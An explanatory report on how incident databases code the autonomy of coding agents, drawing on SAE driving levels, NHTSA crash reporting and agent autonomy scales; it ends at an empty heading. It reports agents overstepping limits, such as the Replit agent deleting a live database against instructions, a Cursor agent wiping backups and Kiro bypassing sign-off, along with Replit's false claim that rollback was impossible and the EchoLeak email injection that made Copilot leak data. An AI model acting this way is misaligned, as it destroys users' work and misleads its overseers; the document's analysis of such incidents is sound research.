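# Autonomy-level fields for coding AI agent incidents and their reliability

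## What an autonomy field is and why incident databases want one

A coding agent is a program that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. In July 2025, one made by the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which a team agrees to change nothing (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The customer, Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Someone entering this event in a database of AI incidents would have to decide what to write under "autonomy".

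An autonomy field is the part of a database entry that records how independently of people a system was acting when something went wrong. The Replit event seems to belong at some middle level, because Lemkin had given the agent its task and was working with it day by day, though by his account nobody approved the deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the event in the higher of two bands, while *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes it as semi-autonomous, one step below the top of a four-level scale. The two codes are compatible, but anyone who merges the datasets has to work out what they have in common.

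### From reports to a record

An incident record is a database entry for one harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system. Editors build it from news articles, court filings, company statements and users' posts. At the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, editors file each source as a report under a numbered incident. They describe the incident in their own words, usually in about 500 characters. The database lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025, with five reports attached, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

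Five reports of an incident may come from fewer than five witnesses. The Register's article drew on Lemkin's blog, and SFist (2025) relayed screenshots he had posted on X. The company's account came from its chief executive, whose apology Tom's Hardware reported. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to start with a primary public document where one exists, such as a regulator's notice or a company disclosure, and then turn to independent reporting with clear sourcing. They accept a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Evidence about coding agents will often begin with such a post, because the user may be the only outsider who saw the session.

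A coder, which some sources call an annotator, is the person or program that reads the reports and fills in the fields. The term has nothing to do with writing software. Coders follow a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes a codebook with an autonomy section. That section asks who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed, then lists the allowed answers, including "unknown". Coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the incident's reports. The study used two language models as coders, one of which labelled all 9,001 incidents in the collection.

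The AI Incident Database's four core tagging fields cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved, but not autonomy. Researchers record autonomy through a taxonomy, an extra set of fields they apply to existing records. The main taxonomy with an autonomy field comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its first edition defined the level of autonomy as the degree to which a system functions independently of human intervention, and the database still displays that definition. CSET developed and applied its later harm taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, ending a year before the Replit deletion. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications when the database held more than 750. Anyone who wants an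 autonomy code for a recent coding-agent incident will usually have to assign it themselves.

### What the AI Incident Database vouches for

Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The database records public allegations and, they write, "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". A title is an editor's summary of what the sources support, not a finding of liability or technical cause. This is why Incident 1152 describes the agent as having "reportedly" executed unauthorized commands. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own monitor, and the AI-generated summary in its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states without any such qualifier that the agent ignored instructions and deleted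 the data.

An autonomy code has the same status. If a coder records that no person approved the deletion, the code means at most that the sources, taken together, support that account. Every record in Kumar and colleagues' registry includes a quotation, and they likewise note that the quotation establishes that a source made a claim but does not validate every detail of it.

Reports often don't mention whether the agent had to wait for consent. A codebook needs a separate value for this source silence, because it is different from a report that consent was not required. Without that value, coders will guess based on how they think the product normally works.

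### Terms for human involvement

| Term | Meaning | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must actively choose before the action happens | The agent displays a command that would erase a table and does nothing until the developer clicks "run" |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it in real time | The agent edits one file after another while the developer follows along, able to stop it |
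| Approval step | A point at which the system must wait for a person's consent before it acts | The tool blocks every change to the live server until an engineer signs off |
| Permitted autonomy | What the product or its settings allowed the agent to do without asking | The settings let the agent run any command in the project folder |
| Exercised autonomy | What the agent did without asking in the event | Under those same settings, the agent asked before it deleted the folder, and the developer agreed |

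With a human in the loop, an action never takes place if the person does nothing, but with a human on the loop, it goes ahead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in its summary of the OECD's levels of action autonomy, contrasting a system that proceeds only if the human approves with one that acts unless a human steps in. The override also has to be usable. Wang and colleagues include a case in which a Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Even a developer watching the screen throughout would have had little chance to stop it.

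An approval step is easy to confuse with an instruction. Lemkin's screenshots, as SFist relayed them, show the agent admitting that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". That directive is good evidence of what Lemkin wanted, but not of an approval step, because an instruction typed into a chat does not by itself make the software wait. A coder who enters "human in the loop" because a news story mentions "permission" has recorded the user's wish as a property of the system.

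An agent may exercise less autonomy than it is permitted, or more. One with wide permissions may still stop and ask, as in the last row of the table, while another may act alone where an organisation's rules require consent. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off that the company required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Someone who coded this incident from the company's policy would record two approvers, although nobody approved the change.

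Kumar and colleagues code the authority the agent exercised in the event, not the maximum the vendor advertises. Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as something the deployment fixes in advance, but they also code each incident from the role people actually held when the failure occurred. This is the sensible choice for an incident database because each record concerns one event, while marketing copy describes a product across all its uses.

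### Autonomy, capability and causal role

Autonomy is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next, whereas capability is what it could do. The same model, equally able to write a destructive command, may pause before each command in one configuration and run unattended for an hour in another. Wang and colleagues base their study on this distinction, because the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. A strong model behind an approval step therefore belongs at a lower autonomy level than a weak script that runs unwatched, even if that looks odd to a reader who takes "autonomous" to mean "advanced".

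Atherton and McGregor apply similar reasoning to the tag "AI agent systems". Editors need evidence that the system took consequential steps, such as deleting files, modifying code or sending messages. Access to tools is not enough, nor is the word "agentic" in a press release.

Causal role, meaning whether the system or a person carried out the harmful act, is also separate from autonomy. Kumar and colleagues give it its own field with four values: the agent acted, the AI was the target of an attack, a human acted on the AI's output, or a tester only elicited a response. If a developer copies a faulty command from a chat window and runs it, the human acted on the output, and the chatbot's autonomy in that event was low. The two fields agree in this case, which may be why people confuse them.

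A system can act in an incident and still have a low autonomy level, and this happens often enough that the two need separate coding. In EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the message. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, Copilot acted, because it made the request that leaked the data with no human choice in between. But they give EchoLeak their lowest autonomy level, "assistant", because the retrieval happened during an interaction that the user had started and the system was not in charge of an ongoing task. Their registry has 336 records of generative systems in which the agent acted, and 83 of these carry the "assistant" label.

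The AI Incident Database treats a system as implicated if the harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way without it. A fraudster's use of a voice clone and an agent's wiping of a disk can both meet this test, so inclusion in the database does not establish what causal role the system played. Atherton and McGregor warn that the test does not assign sole responsibility to the system. An autonomy code does not assign blame either.

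### What the field is for

Paeth and colleagues argue that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing recurrence as its metadata, the structured fields that let readers search and compare incidents. CSET likewise offers its harm framework as a way to make different monitoring efforts comparable. The comparisons people want to make about autonomy are fairly specific.

An autonomy field lets researchers examine whether harm differs by autonomy level. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into twelve kinds of interaction failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, though in different forms. At low autonomy, a journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered with declarations of love could close the window. At high autonomy, Lemkin learned of the deletion after it was complete. This finding is qualitative, and Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the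 relative number of incidents in each autonomy band. Kumar and colleagues report that the share of records with realized harm, meaning harm that a real party suffered, rises with the autonomy label. They don't attribute the rise to autonomy, because records with different labels also differ in how the events came to light.

Companies that build or deploy agents want to know whether approval steps help. They may not always do so. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check an automated recommendation came to accept it without the scrutiny they were meant to provide. Incident records could show approval steps that failed in this way, but they are much less likely to show ones that worked. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an event contained by a built-in safeguard usually doesn't count even as a near harm. If a developer refused a disastrous command at a permission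 prompt, the event would probably never enter the database. Reports of failures also tend to leave out the controls. Kumar and colleagues found no information on control outcomes in the sources for 390 of their 487 records, and they excluded control outcomes from their quantitative analysis.

An autonomy field could also help show whether incidents increasingly involve agents that act alone. Of Wang and colleagues' incidents, 242 (about 35%) fell in the high band, which is at best a baseline. Measuring a trend requires applying the same field by the same rules every year, and CSET's coding stopped in 2024. Even an unbroken series would track only what gets published. Atherton and McGregor caution that the archive overrepresents prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and that incident counts are not safety rates unless the researcher also knows how much the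 systems were used.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which coders working separately give the same incident the same code. Validity is whether the code is true of the event. When two coders using the same scale choose different levels for an incident, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong level.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells a newspaper that his agent wiped a folder "on its own". Two coders read the article separately and both record that no person was involved, so they agree perfectly. The vendor later publishes the session log, which shows that the agent displayed the delete command and waited, and that the developer pressed "yes". The correct code was "human in the loop". Additional coders would have made the same mistake because they would have read the same article.

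The Replit coverage could similarly mislead coders filling in a related field, reversibility. The agent claimed that it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin seemed to believe it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. Two coders who had only the agent's claim would both have recorded an irreversible loss. The OECD's entry refers to permanent data loss.

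Double coding is still worthwhile because it catches careless reading and vague rules. According to the AI Incident Database's description of the CSET taxonomy process, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the results, and a random selection goes through a further quality check. Mistakes still happen, according to the same description.

A field can also achieve high agreement by recording less detail. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two lead authors separately coded 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, but they had only two bands to choose from. The study used two because reports rarely document approval requirements consistently enough to support more. The high band therefore includes both agents whose proposals a person approves and agents that a person only observes. Even if coders always agree on that band and are always right, their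 coding provides no evidence on whether approval steps help.

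## Driving-automation levels and what crash reporting shows about applying them

Proposed autonomy scales for software agents often borrow from the levels that carmakers use for driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually known as J3016, defines six levels. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required crash reports based on these levels, so there are several years of experience with assigning levels to real crashes.

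### The questions that separate the levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, bases its driving-automation levels on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. The task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, but not choosing where to go and when. A feature's level depends on who does each part of the task, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and in what conditions the feature can operate.

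| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to drive | Limited |
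| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

The job of watching the road passes from the person to the system between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 user may stop supervising but must respond to the system's requests to intervene. A Level 4 user doesn't have to respond, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. A driverless shuttle confined to one city centre is Level 4, and SAE International considers it incorrect to call such a vehicle fully automated.

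Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level. It can brake hard without the driver's input, but it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0. Kumar and colleagues' low autonomy label for EchoLeak follows similar reasoning.

### A level describes a design

SAE International defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the person and the system, regardless of what either does. A driver who stops looking at the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and the feature is still Level 1. A malfunction doesn't change the level either. The manufacturer decides the level along with the feature's other requirements, and SAE International says that the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived".

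Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its owner can still drive it by hand at Level 0. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

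To assign an SAE level to a crash, a coder therefore needs to know which feature was engaged and what level the manufacturer designed that feature to have. Vehicle data or a witness may identify the feature, but evidence from the crash scene cannot establish its design level.

SAE International also calls level assignments nominal rather than ordinal. The numbers are names for categories, even though the table appears to rank them, so an average SAE level for a set of crashes would be meaningless. Researchers who use an autonomy field usually do want an order, from less independent to more, and they have to justify that order themselves.

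### Older scales, and the dispute over levels

Long before J3016, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in their 1978 work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording most later authors use, the computer offers no help at level 1, offers options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

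The step from level 5 to level 6 closely matches the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Levels 7 to 9 differ instead in how much the person hears afterwards. To choose between levels 7 and 8 for the Replit deletion, a coder would have to find out whether the agent reported it unprompted or only when Lemkin asked, which has no bearing on whether anyone approved the deletion.

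*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent might read server logs and diagnose a fault without help, propose a repair, and then wait for a developer to click "run". It would rate high on the first two functions and much lower on the last. A single rating would hide either the approval step or how much the agent had done before it.

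Some critics wanted to drop levels entirely. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also pointed out that one system may perform different functions at different levels at the same time, and that the mix changes during a mission. Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions, a machine's ability to manage without help and its freedom to direct itself. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, which a single scale cannot represent.

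Mica Endsley defended levels of automation against their critics in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argued that designers have to decide how much a machine does and how much a person does, whether or not they call the result a level. Defenders could also point to a 2014 analysis in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. They found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when the automation failed, especially once the machine was choosing actions and not just presenting information. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed how far this generalises. They did not find the same trade-off in their 2020 analysis of studies with professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators.

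A contributor to SAE J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, that the standard is a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and internally coherent. The contributor also rejected labels such as "Level 2-Plus", saying there are no levels in between.

The critics are right that a single number loses information, but their objection applies most strongly to scales that combine several questions. An incident database field that records only whether a person had to approve the harmful action can still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of the whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues' four ratings would be more informative, but public reports rarely contain enough detail to fill in all four.

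### How the US regulator turns levels into crash data

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. After public comment, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had decided to keep the order in its current form. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

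The order reduces SAE's six levels to two groups. An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) is Level 1 or 2, although Level 1 crashes are not reportable. An automated driving system (ADS) is Level 3, 4 or 5. Companies report which type was engaged, and NHTSA asks for the specific SAE level only if it investigates further. NHTSA has the legal power to demand answers, but it still settled for two categories in its routine data, much as Wang and colleagues settled for two autonomy bands.

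A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the car rejected the attempt or the driver abandoned it. A report can therefore list a system as engaged even if the driver was steering at impact or the system never took control. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition of "engaged" among the key changes in the previous amendment, so analysts who combine data from different years should check which definition applied.

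NHTSA defends the 30-second window on the grounds that control takes time to pass between a car and its driver, and that drivers sometimes misunderstand whether they or the car are in control. A narrower rule would miss crashes in which the system created the danger and then handed control to the driver. The broad rule works well for finding crashes worth investigating, but it doesn't establish whether the system or the driver was in control.

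The two groups also have different reporting thresholds. A crash in either group must be reported if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. ADS crashes must also be reported if a vehicle needed towing or if there was property damage, generally above $1,000. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year for Level 2 systems and about 5,400 for ADS, even though Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles. These figures can't show which kind of system is safer, because some minor crashes count for ADS but not for Level 2. The agency also doesn't collect mileage, and it describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

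NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that ADS vehicles tend to record and transmit detailed data, whereas many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on. Level 2 cars are mostly privately owned, and a manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. If the owner doesn't mention that the system was on and the car kept no record, the crash may never be reported. A manufacturer with good telemetry can look worse than a competitor because it knows about more of its crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version of the order for doing little about underreporting by companies.

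Early crash reports are provisional. A company must file within days of learning of a serious crash, whether or not it has verified the facts, and must update the report if it later receives materially different information about certain fields, including engagement status. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of the initial Level 2 reports and 4% of the urgent ADS reports. Autonomy codes for software incidents should also be provisional and open to updates, since a vendor's account often arrives after the first news story.

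Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the feature version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. An outside coder would need the version name and the narrative more than anything else on the form to work out the exact SAE level.

### A worked case: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. She took hold of the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

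SAE's approach points to Level 4, because a level reflects the maker's design intent and Uber was developing the system for driverless ride-hailing. The General Order didn't exist in 2018, but under its current wording the system would clearly be an ADS. NHTSA treats a prototype as an ADS if it is meant to become one, whether or not a safety operator is present. The system would also count as engaged, because the operator grabbed for the wheel at the last moment, well within the 30-second window. If the rule covered only the instant of impact, Uber could have argued that a person was in control.

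A coder who starts from the operator's job would instead choose Level 2, because Uber expected her to watch the road and intervene, as a Level 2 driver does. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system drove, and Uber's software delayed emergency action for one second after detecting an imminent collision. The test car depended on its operator in an emergency, whereas a finished Level 4 car would not.

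Neither "Level 2" nor "Level 4" shows that the system was driving while the person assigned to watch it was not watching. "Level 4" alone would omit the operator, and "Level 2" alone would wrongly suggest an ordinary driver-assistance product. The most useful entry for an incident record would be "human on the loop" for the arrangement, with a note that supervision had lapsed. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so the override was usable. The Cursor deletion, by contrast, left almost no time to react.

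### How consistently people assign SAE levels

Nobody seems to have published an inter-coder agreement figure for SAE levels. The closest work is the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research group. The report describes a method for classifying features and illustrates it by collecting descriptions of example features and assigning each feature a level. It does not test whether people working separately would assign the same levels.

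NHTSA's experience offers indirect evidence that autonomy-level fields may be unreliable. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, even though they had only two categories to choose from and far better access to the facts than any outside coder. The agency is working with them on corrections. It leaves reports out of its ADS and Level 2 charts when the company entered the system type as unknown, and it publishes data with no reported type in a separate file. This is better than guessing, but the charts therefore cover only crashes that someone could classify.

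NHTSA doesn't say how common the errors were, so they can't be used to calculate an agreement rate. But they show that a well-written standard isn't enough to produce accurate codes. Incident coders working from news stories about software should expect to do worse unless their codebook is simpler or their evidence is better.

### What transfers to coding agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank interface, proposes five levels for AI agents, modelled on UK law for automated vehicles. Responsibility moves from the user to the developer as the user loses control. At Levels 1 and 2 the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight. Responsibility starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4, and at Level 5 the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

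The scale from Soder and colleagues is a framework for liability, and it would make a poor incident field. Each level combines how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can reach. A narrow script that deletes files unattended would score low on generality and high on control, the kind of mismatch Bradshaw and colleagues warned about. The position of Level 3 is also unclear. Soder and colleagues place it among the levels where responsibility starts to shift, but in their rules of thumb they group it with Levels 1 and 2, where the user is still in charge. Another proposal avoids some of these problems by defining an agent's level by the user's role, from operator to observer.

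Driving levels have a deeper limitation as a model because they include no approval step. A car at speed can't wait for consent before each steering movement, so J3016 doesn't need a level that requires it. A coding agent can wait for hours until someone approves a command. Whether it had to wait is usually the most important fact about its autonomy, and a scale copied from driving has no natural place for it. J3016 also leaves the choice of destination to people, whereas coding agents often choose intermediate goals for themselves. Lemkin complained that the agent did something he had never asked for, which is closer to a car picking a new destination than to a car steering badly.

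The evidence on coding agents is also weaker than the evidence on cars. Makers of coding agents don't assign their products levels under a shared standard, as carmakers do, so whoever codes an incident has to infer the level. No rule requires agents to have an event recorder, and no counterpart to the General Order requires companies to disclose which mode an agent was in when it deleted a database. Session logs often exist, but the user or vendor decides whether anyone else sees them. Soder and colleagues recommend mandatory logging of agents' decisions, which would help incident coders even if nobody adopted the five levels.

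Settings can also change within a session. A developer may approve each command for an hour, grow tired of the prompts and switch on automatic approval, only for the agent to delete a folder a minute later. J3016 applies its level to the feature in use at the time, not to the car, and an incident report should likewise record the setting in force when the agent took the harmful action. The 30-second window is harder to apply because an agent can run many commands in that time. Whoever classifies the incident should instead trace the commands that led to the harm and check whether the setting changed along the way.

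NHTSA records the type of system separately from whether it was engaged, which is also worth copying. For an agent incident, the corresponding distinction is between the autonomy the agent was permitted and the autonomy it exercised. Separate fields let a database record a product's approval setting without implying that anyone used it.

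## Choosing a scale: agent autonomy frameworks and existing incident fields compared

Analysts can classify a coding agent's autonomy in an incident using a scale from agent designers or from researchers who have already coded incidents. The designers usually explain their levels more fully, while the incident researchers add a rule about which moment to code. Level 1 is the least autonomous level in one prominent agent framework but the most autonomous in CSET's taxonomy, so merging the numeric codes without converting them could reverse a finding.

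### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | The whole workflow; the agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them |
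| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | The user can edit the plan and the agent's output, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies preferences, expertise and feedback while the agent leads | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The user can choose beforehand which actions need approval, then accept or reject them |
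| 5 | Observer | Follows the agent's activity logs | An emergency off-switch and nothing else |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the scale with one request to an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At Level 1, the user looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report without consulting anyone. Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A news story about a deleted database will almost never include the detail needed to distinguish these two levels.

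Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can keep the model, tools and working environment the same and still choose how often the agent has to involve the user. They contrast this view with earlier frameworks, which suggest that powerful capabilities belong with higher levels of autonomy.

This is a good reason to keep capability out of an autonomy field. But it also means the five levels describe how much autonomy an agent is permitted, which may differ from how much it exercises in a particular event. Feng and colleagues classify Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, as Level 2. When a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues list that purchase among their high-autonomy failures. Both classifications can be right, because Wang and colleagues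 are classifying a single event rather than the product.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. A certificate would help a coder establish what the agent was permitted to do, but not what it did. Their proposed test for assigning a level is less useful because it comes close to measuring capability rather than autonomy. An evaluator starts the agent on a task with no help, adds user involvement until the agent succeeds, and assigns the level from the help it needed. An agent that succeeds alone counts as Level 5.

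*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rank the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. Coders may therefore find a user-role level in a company's own account of an incident, and should treat it as evidence of permitted autonomy.

### Other frameworks a coder may meet

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), name their autonomy levels after the AI's role, not the user's. *Defining AI Agents* lists these roles as tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, with a fully autonomous agent above them. "Consultant" here means an AI that a person calls on for advice, at a fairly low level of autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom a fairly independent agent calls on. The word is therefore ambiguous in an incident record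 that doesn't name the scale.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its scale, adapted from the one for driving automation, starts with a system that can act only as its principal (whoever it acts for) dictates. The paper grades efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, so its autonomy scale doesn't mix different questions as Soder and colleagues' scale does. However, the external control may come from another AI system, and Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be an AI. If a second agent approved every command, the first could score low on either scale with no person involved. An incident codebook should therefore specify that only a person's approval counts.

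*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, then functions and their inputs, then whether to continue and which step comes next. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code. Almost every coding agent does this, so applying the scale literally would give them all the same level, including an agent that asks permission for each command.

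Mirsky's six-level scale depends partly on whether an agent can recognise its own limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that a Level 2 agent completes well-defined subtasks alone, while a Level 3 agent also notices when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents in that study sent email, ran shell commands and managed files by themselves, but the researchers placed them at Level 2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. An agent that wipes a server unsupervised could therefore get a mid-scale code because it fails to recognise when it should stop.

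The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems is closer to what an incident coder needs. A system with no action autonomy cannot act on its own output. At low autonomy it acts if a person agrees, at medium autonomy it acts unless a person vetoes, and at high autonomy it acts without human involvement. But the framework classifies whole systems, and a coding agent may need consent for some actions but not others.

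### Fields that researchers have applied to incidents

CSET's field has three levels, and Level 1 is the most autonomous. At Level 1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At Level 2, it acts by itself, but a person can override it in real time. At Level 3, it offers information or suggestions to a person who actively chooses whether to proceed. CSET had applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents when it stopped classifying them in June 2024.

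The published definitions differ in ways that could change how an incident is coded. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page describes Level 2 as a person "actively observes" the system. The field definitions that the database displays for CSET's annotators mention only that a person can observe and override it. In the Tempe crash, the operator could have watched the road but was looking at her phone, which is Level 2 under the looser wording and arguably Level 1 under the stricter one. The same problem will arise when developers leave an agent running in one window while they work in another.

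CSET seems to have written Level 3 for advisory systems. A coding agent that displays a command, waits for a click and then runs it does more than advise. Level 3 is still the most plausible code because the person actively chooses, but neither version of the definition mentions a system that carries out the approved action.

Kumar and colleagues use four labels in their registry: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. They use "approval-gated copilot" only when a consequential action or a connection to a tool requires explicit confirmation. They code the Replit deletion as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a coding task the user had delegated. Their example of full autonomy is the Remoteli posting bot, which continuously selected text from the input it monitored and published it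 without human review.

The scale combines two criteria. The lowest label, "assistant", depends on who was in charge of the task, while "approval-gated copilot", which ranks above it, depends on a confirmation step. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot leaked data without anyone's consent, yet its "assistant" label ranks below the one for agents that have to ask. The labels can still be useful, but a higher label doesn't always mean less human consent.

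Wang and colleagues put an incident in the low autonomy band if the user led or shared the work and was involved in everything the agent contributed. They put it in the high band if the agent led and the user only delegated the task, approved the agent's proposals or observed what it had done. They used only two bands because public reports have gaps.

Each field also comes with its own rule about timing:

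- CSET's annotators code how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident.
- Kumar and colleagues code the highest level of independent action shown in the event.
- Wang and colleagues code the role that the people around the agent held at the moment of failure.

All three rules lead to the same moment in a nine-second deletion, but they can diverge when the harm comes later. In one incident, the app-building agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The failure presumably happened when the agent wrote the check, and the user may have been at the keyboard then. A coder following CSET's rule could instead look at the time of the exposure, long after the agent had finished. Kumar and colleagues' rule covers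 the whole event, so a coder would have to find its least supervised step. A codebook for coding agents should specify that autonomy is coded at the action that led to the harm, because bugs often cause harm weeks after an agent writes them.

### Whether the AI Incident Database records autonomy

Wang and colleagues write that neither repository they used, the AI Incident Database or a similar collection called AIAAIC, records the autonomy level at which an agent ran. Kumar and colleagues say the AI Incident Database does cover this partially, because of CSET's optional field.

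Kumar and colleagues' description is more accurate, but Wang and colleagues are right for most practical purposes. The database's editors do not record autonomy as part of an ordinary entry. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents, none of them recently, and these make up no more than a fifth of the 1,505 in the June 2026 copy of the database that Wang and colleagues used. Even the incidents CSET coded lack other facts that Wang and colleagues want repositories to record, such as whether a checkpoint existed and how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. The CSET field is a reasonable starting point for studying, say, vehicle incidents before mid-2024, but it contains very little about coding agents.

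### A crosswalk between the scales

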